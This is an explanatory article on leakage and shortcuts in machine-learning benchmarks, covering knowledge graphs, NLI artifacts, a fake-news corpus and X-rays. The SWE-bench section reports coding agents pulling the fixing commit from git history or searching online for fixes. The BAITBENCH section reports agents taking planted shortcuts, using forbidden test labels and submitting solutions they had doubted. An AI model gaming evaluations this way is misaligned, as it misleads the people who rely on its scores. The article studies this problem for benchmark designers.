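A clue may appear only when parts of the input are combined. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to each sentence in a pair. Neither word predicted the label alone, but together they determined it. The same can happen in a graph. Suppose each person's record links to the batch it arrived in and the clerk who entered it, and the batches and clerks happen to correspond to the universities as follows:

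| | Clerk A | Clerk B | Clerk C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | Yale | Duke | Brown |
| Batch 2 | Duke | Brown | Yale |
| Batch 3 | Brown | Yale | Duke |

If all nine combinations are equally common, every batch and every clerk has equal numbers from each university. A one-neighbour lookup then scores 33%, no better than guessing, while a model that combines the two links scores 100%. Removing either relation would expose the leak only if the designer's own model had learned the combination.

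Feng and colleagues found a milder case in SNLI, a real dataset of sentence pairs. A model that saw only the second sentence of each pair was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence, which seems useless to a human reader, raised this to 74.6%. With that noun, the model correctly classified 15% of the pairs that the first model had got wrong. Researchers often treat such pairs as the hard, clean part of a dataset.

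The datasets that Shomer and colleagues rebuilt had a similar problem. The two FB15k-237 test graphs seem to pass when tested with PageRank, which scores only 9.1% and 12.4%. But the simple rules of Meilicke and colleagues reach 64% and 60% on the same graphs, against 70% and 65% for ULTRA, according to the University of Mannheim page that accompanies their work. Ranking answers by popularity alone reaches 50% and 36%, which beats all five models that Shomer and colleagues had trained for the task.

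## Comparable shortcuts in text, image and software benchmarks

Shortcuts also inflate scores on benchmarks for software, text and images. Sometimes the input contains the answer, as when a code repository still includes the later change that fixed a bug. Designers can delete such answers. Doing this lowered some coding agents' scores by 3 to 14 points and barely affected others. Often the input contains only cues that correlate with the answer, such as a news agency's writing style, and these are much harder to delete. A fake-news classifier still scored 0.93 out of 1 without its 1,000 most useful words.

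### Bug fixes in a repository's history

The closest parallel to a university node is a commit, which is a saved version of a software project. Each commit links to the one before it, so a project's history is a graph. SWE-bench and its successors collect real bugs that someone has already fixed. They give an AI agent the code from before the fix and run tests to check the agent's repair.

Resetting a repository to an old commit does not delete the newer commits. The commit with the fix often remains, and it gives away the answer much as a label-revealing node does in a graph benchmark. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) points out that a single standard command can find this commit. The command works offline, so cutting off internet access does not prevent this.

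Researchers found the leak by inspecting the repositories and reading logs of what agents did. In one log from *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the commit that fixed a bug in Django, a web framework. The model checked that its copy of the code lacked the fix, then reproduced the fix, including the comments.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post by the coding company Cursor, Jain writes that the SWE-bench team has since removed later commits from the environments it distributes. But older copies, including Cursor's own, stayed in use. *Arctic-SWE* reports that a later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, still includes the commits that contain the fixes.

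As with graphs, an incomplete deletion can leave the answer readable. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, found that the code preparing a multilingual version of SWE-bench had cleaned the histories of Python projects, but for projects in other languages had removed only the connection to the online repository. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) adds that an agent can still open a commit by its identifier after the branches that lead to it are deleted. That study therefore erased the commits themselves, checked that none remained and stopped 12 runs that failed the check. In five other runs, the agent read an older commit that had changed one of the files the fix changes. Those commits predate the task, so removing them would change it.

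*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured how the later commits affected results on SWE-bench Pro. Each model ran five times on 731 tasks with the internet off. Jain instead removed the whole history and most internet access at the same time. The table gives the percentage of SWE-bench Pro tasks solved.

| Model | What the researchers removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
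| Claude Opus 4.6 | Later commits | 57.5 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | Later commits | 59.9 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Later commits | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder Next | Later commits | 57.8 | 43.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | All history, most of the web | 87.1 | 73.0 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | All history, most of the web | 74.7 | 54.0 |

Of the 13 models in the main comparison of *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, three lost more than 3 points. The others changed by about 1 point or less, which could be chance. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from third place to eighth. The losses were mainly among models that normally look through a project's history as they work. Similarly, TGN barely used leaked trade links and gained little from them. GPT-5.4 opened the exact fixing commit in 5.3% of tasks and then solved them, but it lost only 3.3 points, so it could probably have solved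 some of those tasks anyway.

Zheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison with eight models on 300 multilingual tasks. No model scored higher after the cleaning, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell the most, by 8.0 points. The team ran each model only once, so the smaller losses, such as 2.0 points for Qwen 3.6-flash, are weak evidence.

Blocking web access probably caused most of the drop in Jain's figures for Opus 4.8 Max. An AI auditor read that model's 731 logs and found that it had looked up the fix online in 57% of them and in the repository's history in 9%. Blocking both sources also changed rankings. On the multilingual tasks, Opus 4.8 at its lowest effort setting beat Opus 4.6 at its highest by 3.2 points before the block and trailed it by 1.7 points afterward.

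Opus 4.6 lost 6.9 points on SWE-bench Pro in one study and less than 1 in the other, even though the second study blocked more. The size of a leak therefore depends on how researchers run an agent as well as on the model. Jain notes that agents tried to find the fix more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, a prompt that required agents to read the history raised Qwen3.6 27B's score from 51.4% to 66.8%. Without that prompt, the model scored 49.7% on cleaned repositories. The study did not test the prompt on cleaned repositories, so part of the gain may come from older commits, which agents can fairly use.

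An agent can also infer from small traces that an answer exists. In one of Jain's examples, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq, but the installed copy already included the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

### A fake-news corpus with both kinds of clue

A shortcut, as Geirhos and colleagues use the term, can rely on a stated answer or on a cue that merely correlates with the answer. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (Verma, 2026) examines a popular corpus that contains both. The corpus has 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Classifiers routinely reach 99% accuracy on it, although judging whether a story is true generally requires outside evidence.

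The subject field reveals the label, because every genuine article has the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews" and the fake ones have six other subjects. Verma trained a classifier on this field alone, and its F1 score was 1.000. The text also reveals the label in most cases, since the agency's name appears in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. In addition, 19.4% of the test articles had an exact copy in the training set.

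Deleting the agency's name and the duplicates lowered the F1 of a simple word-based classifier only from 0.9935 to 0.9814. (The abstract attributes this drop to all three deletions, but the classifier that scored 0.9935 already had no access to the subject field.)

Two further tests showed why the score stayed so high. Trained on only 543 articles, 2% of the usual number, the classifier still reached 0.933. Such a high score from so few articles suggests a shortcut but doesn't prove one, since some legitimate tasks are also easy to learn. Verma then deleted the 1,000 words the classifier relied on most, and it still scored 0.926. Those words include "said" and the days of the week, which are typical of agency reports, and "video" and "getty", which are typical of web pages with embedded media. The remaining clue is the publisher's style, which runs through the whole text, so a benchmark designer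 cannot remove it by deleting words.

A designer can instead test the model where the cue no longer predicts the label. Verma trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The AUC of the best simple classifier fell slightly, from 0.9995 to 0.987, and that of DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, fell from 1.000 to 0.965. Verma emphasizes average precision, which fell by 5.2 and 12.9 points respectively. But average precision also tends to fall when the target class becomes rarer, and the share of fake articles dropped from 46% to 12%.

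The models failed most clearly on LIAR, a separate collection of fact-checked political statements. Their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, close to guessing, and every model was less accurate than always answering "real". LIAR's statements average 18 words, against 415 for the articles, so the change of format may explain part of the drop. Training on older articles and testing on newer ones barely lowered the AUC, presumably because the publishers kept their style. Splitting by date works well against leaked future links, but it can't be used to detect a cue that stays the same over time.

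### Habits of the people who write the questions

Verma describes the metadata-only and small-sample tests as analogues of the hypothesis-only baseline, a partial-input baseline from natural language inference. In that task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the premise. Crowd workers built SNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs from the previous section, by reading photo captions and writing one hypothesis of each kind for each caption.

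In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, it was right about 53% of the time, compared with 35%.

The workers' habits revealed the labels. To write a false hypothesis, they often added a word such as "nobody" or "never". For a true one, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a possibly true one, they added a reason or purpose. The instructions may have encouraged this, because their example of a true hypothesis described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors", and their example of a possibly true one said puppies were running "to catch a stick".

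Adam Poliak and colleagues reported the same problem in 2018. Their hypothesis-only models did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets, according to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019). *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that the effect was largest where people had written the hypotheses for the dataset. The problem remains when a language model writes the hypotheses. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

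Gururangan and colleagues kept the clues but split the test set into "easy" pairs, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" pairs, which it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 86.5% on all of SNLI, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The 72.7% probably underestimates the model's ability without clues, because the selection favours pairs whose clues point to the wrong label.

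Gururangan and colleagues also explain why deleting the easy examples may not work. If a designer deletes every false hypothesis that contains "no", the word then appears mostly in the other two classes, and a model can learn that "no" rules out "false". The cleaning of MUTAG, the dataset of molecules, went wrong in the same way. Deletion can also remove fair evidence, such as the fact that a dog is an animal. They suggest balancing such words across the labels instead, so that the words no longer predict the label.

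Another approach keeps the data and changes the training. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples that a hypothesis-only model already classifies confidently. Without this step, accuracy on SNLI was 0.2 points lower. This small difference is weak evidence for or against the method, because models can still use clues in the hypothesis to score well on SNLI's test set.

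A benchmark may not be useful even if hypothesis-only models, which don't see the premise, score low on it. These models do poorly on *Adversarial NLI* (2019), but a leading full model of the time did little better on the benchmark's two later rounds. The questions were too hard for that model, so we can't tell from its score whether it was using the premise.

### Signs of the hospital in chest X-rays

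The standard image example comes from a 2018 study by John Zech and co-authors, which Geirhos and colleagues discuss. A network seemed to detect pneumonia well in X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did much worse on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker in the scan, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than others.

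Suppose two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 300 cases of pneumonia at one and 10 at the other. A model that gives every X-ray from the first hospital the same high score and every X-ray from the second the same low score has an AUC of 0.78, without using any information from the lungs. An ordinary test set from the same two hospitals would not reveal the shortcut.

A designer could cover the marker, but scanners and image processing may also differ between hospitals, and a network could use those differences instead. Testing on images from a hospital that supplied no training data is more reliable. The breast cancer contest in the first section had a similar fault, but there the clue was a patient number, which the organisers could have deleted.

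### Planting a shortcut on purpose

In all these cases, researchers had to work out afterwards which shortcuts the models were using. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted the shortcuts themselves. They asked seven AI agents to build models that predict a target from tables of numbers. Each agent could check its score on a public test set. A second, hidden test set lacked the shortcut.

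In one task, many rows come from the same source, such as one user or device. The target for a row from source $e$ is

$$y = \beta^\top x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the row's 50 measurements, $\beta$ is a set of weights shared by all rows, and $b_e$ is an offset that the measurements do not reveal. An agent can learn $\beta$, which also works for new sources. It can also average the known targets for each source, which captures $b_e$ and works only for sources in the training data. This is the same kind of lookup as reading a person's label from a shared neighbour. In another task, the public test rows have near-copies in the training set. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so there is nothing to learn.

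AI judges classified 57.1% of runs as reward hacking, meaning that the agent raised its score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The rate was 82.5% with shared sources, 72.5% with near-copies and 16.3% with coin flips. Of the seven agents, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. In half of the runs, the prompt warned against such shortcuts, but this lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of that fall, while DeepSeek V4 Pro took the shortcut more often with the warning.

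The term "reward hacking" suggests more intent than these rates can establish. Under their instructions, the judges also counted solutions that came to rely on the shortcut through ordinary optimisation. Without the warning, the agents' instructions did not forbid averaging by source, and the stated goal was the best public score. Averaging by source would be sensible if a model's future users were the same people as in the training data. The rate for the coin-flip task, however, leaves out some rule-breaking. Agents often used the test labels to compare candidate models, which their instructions prohibited, but the judges counted this only if it affected the final solution.

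Many agents noticed the shortcut. Prasad and colleagues had another AI judge read the runs that both main judges had classified as reward hacking. Among the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed awareness of the shortcut in all of its runs in this group. In 34.7% of them, it explicitly questioned whether the shortcut was valid but still submitted the solution.

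## When removal makes the task unrealistic

Removing evidence that reveals the label makes a benchmark a better test of inference, but it can also make the task less like the one a deployed model will do. Real graphs contain team memberships, employers and sometimes inverse links, and a deployed model should use them. Filtering can also change which cases a score covers, and it made about 6.7% of the test facts in WN18RR practically unanswerable. A low score on a filtered benchmark may therefore reflect missing information in the input rather than a weak model.

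### Missing because unknown, or deleted by the designer

The case for removal is that people use these models to fill in missing links. Someone asks where Ana studied because her alumniOf link is missing, so a model that has only learned to read that link is of no help. *TRIAGE* (2026) gives this kind of justification for FB15k-237, whose designers removed inverse and duplicate relations so that scores would reflect "inference rather than memorization". Missing links are common. Rossi and colleagues cite findings that over 70% of the people in Freebase have no recorded birthplace and over 99% have no recorded ethnicity.

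The argument against removal is that when one fact about Ana is missing, the rest of her record is usually still available. A system that ignores her rowing club will fill fewer gaps than one that uses it. Even a reversed link can be fair evidence. Akrami and colleagues reject Freebase's automatic inverse pairs, but they accept that some reversed links are worth predicting, either because the two relations merely correlate or because the data collectors did not record both directions together.

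The criterion in *Leakage in data mining* is whether the information would be legitimately available when the model has to predict. Both sides can accept that criterion, but they still need to settle what else is missing when the label is missing, and the answer can differ even for a single link. For example, the coach Edmund Dollard's link to Syracuse Orange nearly gives away his university. If Wikidata's editors had recorded his team but not his university, a model should use the team. If nobody had researched his life, both facts would be missing, and a test that kept the team link would be too easy.

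Dollard's university was known, and Abboud and Ceylan deleted it from the record. They kept everything else that editors had written about Dollard, including the team, which may make WIKIALUMNI too easy. They also removed Syracuse University from the whole graph. This may make the task too hard, because in real use the university would still be there, along with its location and its other graduates.

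A clue can even be legitimate every time it appears and still inflate the score. As an invented example, suppose a model is right about 90% of people who have a revealing team link and 35% of people who don't. If 40% of the people in the benchmark have such a link, the model scores

$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.35 = 57\%$$

If only 10% of people whose university is really unknown have one, its accuracy in use is

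$$0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.35 = 40.5\%$$

The model does nothing wrong in either case. The benchmark simply contains too many people with good records.

Designers often avoid the question of whether a removal is realistic by deleting links at random. *OMNIA* (2026), which uses language models to complete knowledge graphs, removes 20% of the triples uniformly at random and treats them as the missing facts. It acknowledges that random removal does not reproduce everything that real graphs leave implicit, but argues that it captures the main challenge.

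*Link Prediction Accuracy on Real-World Networks Under Non-Uniform Missing Edge Patterns* (He, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) points out that missing links in real networks tend to cluster. If a group of close friends ignores a survey, all the links among them are missing, and if a laboratory never studies a protein, all of its interactions are missing. The study tested nine link-prediction methods on 250 networks under 20 patterns of missing links. The patterns changed the scores considerably but rarely changed which method was best. One method, which combines many measures of a network's structure, had the highest average score in 109 of the 120 combinations of pattern and network type.

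This is only partly reassuring for benchmark designers. He and colleagues varied the links they gave the methods, but always chose the hidden test links uniformly at random. Their results therefore don't show what happens when the questions mostly concern people with sparse records. The networks were also small, with fewer than 900 nodes each, and had no relation types.

Removal can also create a task that few people would need to do. Hong and colleagues left venues out of their AMiner graph to make "a harder classification task". But someone sorting published papers by field would normally know the venue and could look up its field. A model without venues would more naturally be used to sort new manuscripts, which have hardly any citations from other papers. The AMiner graph keeps its citation links, so it doesn't represent that use well either.

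### Unanswerable facts in WN18RR

Rossi and colleagues report that WN18RR's test set contains 212 nodes that never appear in its training set. A model that learns a vector for each node learns nothing about these nodes, so it cannot make reasonable predictions for about 6.7% of the test facts.

Removing inverse relations probably caused this. Suppose "sunflower" had only two links in WN18, one to "flower" and one back, with one in the training set and the other in the test set. If a designer drops the relation that was in the training set, the test fact remains, but the model never sees "sunflower" during training.

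The effect on scores is modest. RotatE has an MRR of 0.476 on WN18RR. If it scored zero on the unanswerable 6.7% of test facts, it averaged 0.476/0.933 = 0.51 on the rest. So these facts lower its MRR by about 0.03, a small part of its fall from 0.95 on WN18. They could matter more in a comparison with a model that also uses dictionary definitions. Such a model can make a sensible guess about a word it has never seen in the graph, so it would score higher on these facts without being any better at using links.

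Filtering before splitting easily avoids the problem. In *CoDEx*, Safavi and Koutra (2020) built three link-prediction datasets from Wikidata. They first removed relations whose pairs of nodes overlapped by more than 50% with those of another relation. They then split the triples, requiring every node and relation in the validation and test sets to also appear in training.

### Which cases remain

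FB15k-237 has another filter that changes what it measures. According to Rossi and colleagues, its designers made sure that no two nodes linked in training were linked directly in the validation or test sets. This removes many giveaways, but it also means that if someone died in the city where they were born, and the birthplace link is in training, the place of death can't be a test fact. Predicting that someone died in the birthplace given in training will therefore always be wrong in this test, although it would often be right in use.

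*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) audited ten widely used benchmarks. Seven left out between 20% and 99.97% of their source population, and five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. The percentages can't be compared because they are of different things, such as nodes in one benchmark and user-product pairs in another.

WN18RR is useful for measuring the consequences of removal because WordNet still contains everything the benchmark omits. Each node is a set of synonyms. Li counted 112,199 WordNet nodes with at least one link from the benchmark's 11 relations, and WN18RR covers 41,105 of them. The omitted nodes are much more sparsely connected, and about half of them (49.5%) have a single link, compared with 7.8% of the covered nodes. Most of this selection is unrelated to leakage because WN18RR inherited its nodes from WN18.

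Li trained several models on the larger graph and asked them WN18RR's test questions twice, first with only the benchmark's nodes as possible answers and then with the omitted nodes as well. The measure was AUC. If $W$ is the average share of possible answers that the benchmark omits, one model's lead over another is approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{all}} = (1-W)\,\Delta_{\text{kept}} + W\,\Delta_{\text{omitted}}$$

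Here $W$ is 0.634. ConvE trailed DistMult, another model that learns a vector for each node, by 0.0057 on the kept nodes but led by 0.0196 on the omitted ones. Its overall lead is therefore about

$$0.366 \times (-0.0057) + 0.634 \times 0.0196 = 0.010$$

so the ranking of the two models reverses.

This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models. It did not occur in MRR, and it disappeared when the omitted nodes were weighted to match the benchmark's mix of well and poorly connected nodes. So the experiment shows that selection can change a ranking, but gives little reason to think it often does. The choice of measure mattered more, since AUC and MRR gave opposite orders for six of the 15 pairs on the kept nodes alone.

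Li also found that 35% of the test questions come from symmetric relations whose reversed link was in the larger training graph. The repair of WN18 evidently left a substantial leak, although the reversal between ConvE and DistMult remains when those questions are excluded.

*CoDEx* selects well-connected nodes on purpose. Its smallest dataset keeps 2,034 of the 380,038 nodes that Safavi and Koutra first collected, and each had at least 15 links when they selected it. The largest dataset has 77,951 nodes, and the minimum was five links. Symmetric relations, such as diplomatic relations between countries, make up 17.5% of the smallest dataset and 3.3% of the largest. ComplEx ranks first of five models on the smallest and fourth on the largest. Selection may not be the only cause, because the datasets also differ in size. Still, a ranking among well-connected nodes may not hold for the rest.

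The same caution applies to WIKIALUMNI, which includes only people with exactly one recorded alma mater, and only the best-connected graduates of each university. People whose university is unknown probably have fewer links than those in the dataset, and leaving out anyone with two universities removes ambiguous cases. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar problem in autism diagnosis research, where one study excluded borderline cases. Those are often the hardest to diagnose, so excluding them probably made the results look too good.

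The published WIKIALUMNI scores allow a rough estimate of how much this could matter. With all links in place, rGCN beats MLP-BoxE by 0.3 points. With a fifth of the links dropped, it trails by 1.5. If a share $W$ of the people in real use had records like those in the sparser version, rGCN's lead would be

$$0.3\,(1-W) - 1.5\,W$$

which is negative once $W$ exceeds one sixth. So the model that wins on the full benchmark could easily be the wrong choice for filling real gaps. (This treats two separately trained versions of each model as one, and a 0.3-point lead may be chance.) Even the sparser version leaves everyone with at least one link, which a real graph doesn't guarantee.

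### The highest accuracy that the input allows

Deleting clues also lowers the best score that any model could reach. Suppose we knew, for every possible input, what share of people with that input attended each university. The best strategy would always be to predict the most common university for that input, and its expected accuracy is

$$A_{\max} = \sum_x P(x)\, \max_y P(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the share of people with input $x$, and $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that such a person has label $y$. The ceiling is the probability of the most likely label for each input, averaged over all inputs.

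Suppose the remaining clues settle the university for 30% of people, and the others are spread evenly over 24 universities whatever their inputs. Then

$$A_{\max} = 0.30 \times 1 + 0.70 \times \tfrac{1}{24} = 32.9\%$$

No model can be expected to score above about 33%, regardless of its size or training time. A model that scores 30% has therefore achieved 90% of the possible improvement over guessing, which scores 4.2%, even though 30% looks low. Better models could add little here, while more links or text might help a great deal.

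The highest possible score on WIKIALUMNI is unknown, but it is presumably no lower than about 42%, because the best models score 42.4%. No model reaches 50%, which Abboud and Ceylan cite as a sign of the dataset's difficulty. That difficulty could come from clues that are hard to combine or from clues that are missing, and a better model could gain much only in the first case. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, a guide that accompanies software for checking datasets, treats error that no model could remove with the given features as a separate problem from leakage.

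A designer can estimate a rough upper limit on accuracy by grouping people with identical inputs. If 100 people have only a link to the United States, and the most common university among them accounts for eight, no model using links alone can get more than eight of the 100 right. The overall limit is the sum of the largest count in each group, divided by the total number of people. But this method counts a person with a unique input as perfectly predictable. Nearly everyone's text is unique, so the limit is close to 100%, and therefore not useful, when inputs include text.

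Removing clues can't raise the best achievable score, but it can raise a particular model's score. Wang, Dong and colleagues found that deleting links around the subject of a question often made little difference to a question-answering system's score and sometimes raised it. They warn that a lower score is also ambiguous, because the necessary evidence may be gone or the system may be failing to use what remains. The score can also fall because the list of possible answers changed or because the scoring method rejects an acceptable answer.

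### What to report instead of a single score

Four remedies let a reader separate some of these explanations.

| Remedy | How it works | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions | Ask the same test questions with and without the suspect links | How much a model gains from those links when they are available |
| Scores by strength of clue | Sort the test questions by how strongly the input suggests the answer | Whether the model still works when the clues are weak |
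| Graded deletion | Remove more evidence at each step | Which evidence the model depends on |
| Split by time | Train on an old copy of the graph and test on facts that editors added later | How well the model would have filled gaps that editors did fill |

#### Two versions

The comparison isolates the effect of removal only if nothing else changes. That isn't true of FB15k and FB15k-237, or of YAGO3-10 and YAGO3-10-DR, the reduced version that Akrami and colleagues used. YAGO3-10-DR has a third fewer training triples than YAGO3-10, and 3,359 test triples instead of 5,000.

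Akrami and colleagues say nobody should use FB15k or WN18 any more, and they criticise studies that use both FB15k and FB15k-237 and treat the second as merely harder. Their argument is convincing for Freebase's inverse pairs, which no user would need to predict from each other, but less so for team memberships, which users often have.

It would be useful to build two versions of WIKIALUMNI with the same people and labels. One would delete only the alumniOf links and any inverse links, and the other would also delete the universities, their teams and their names in the text. The model would be retrained on each version. Its score on the first would be closer to what a user could expect, and its score on the second would be better evidence that it can infer the labels.

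#### Strength of clue

Researchers can sort the test questions into groups and score each group separately without a second dataset. Akrami and colleagues divided the relations in FB15k's test set into four groups. ConvE's MRR was 0.948 on duplicate relations, 0.881 on relations that connect nearly everything to everything, 0.72 on inverse relations and 0.444 on the rest. Only 106 of the 1,100 relations were in the last group, so an overall average is a poor measure of performance on them.

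Rossi and colleagues offer a finer scale, which they call relational path support. For each relation $r$, they count how often each path $p$ of up to three links connects the head and tail of its training facts. Each path gets the weight

$$w_{r,p} = \frac{n_{r,p}}{\sum_x n_{r,x}} \cdot \log \frac{R}{R_p}$$

where $n_{r,p}$ is the count, $R$ is the number of relations and $R_p$ is the number of relations that ever occur with the path. A path that occurs with almost every relation therefore counts for little. The support for a test fact is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between its own path weights and those of its relation. In their small example, Harry was born in a city in Canada. This supports the fact that he is Canadian (0.71) more than the fact that he works in Canada (0.45).

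The measure doesn't separate fair evidence from leakage, because an inverse link is a one-step path. It also ignores text. For WIKIALUMNI, the one-neighbour lookup would be a simpler way to divide people into those who have a neighbour that nearly determines the label and those who don't, with a separate score for each group. Either way, a low score on the weak-clue questions may underestimate what the model could do, since strong clues in training may have kept it from learning to use weaker ones.

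#### Graded deletion

Abboud and Ceylan delete links at random, which shows how a model performs on a sparser graph but not which links it depends on. Deleting one kind of link at a time, as Wang, Dong and colleagues do, can identify those links. They keep each question and its answer fixed and compare a system's score with its score on the same question when the graph is complete, so differences in difficulty between questions cancel out.

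When clues overlap, the order of deletion affects which clue seems important. Suppose a person's text and team both reveal the university. If the team is deleted first, the model can still predict the university from the text. It fails only once the text is deleted too, so the text seems to be all that mattered. Deleting them in the opposite order makes the team seem important instead. Deleting each kind of evidence on its own, and then both together, would reveal the overlap.

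#### Splitting by time

A time split comes closest to the test in *Leakage in data mining*. A designer could take copies of Wikidata from January and December and test a model on people whose university is listed only in the December copy. If Dollard's team was in the January copy, the model may use it. If an editor added his team and university together in June, the model has neither. Freebase's inverse pairs wouldn't reveal the label, because neither direction would be in the January copy.

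The relevant date is when an editor recorded the fact. Dollard graduated in 1908, but if nobody entered his university until this year, a model couldn't have used it before then. The node text has to come from the January copy too. Even then, a language model trained on later text might already know the answer. Editors also tend to fill gaps for people they can find information about, so even this test gives little evidence of how a model would do on people whose university nobody has been able to find.
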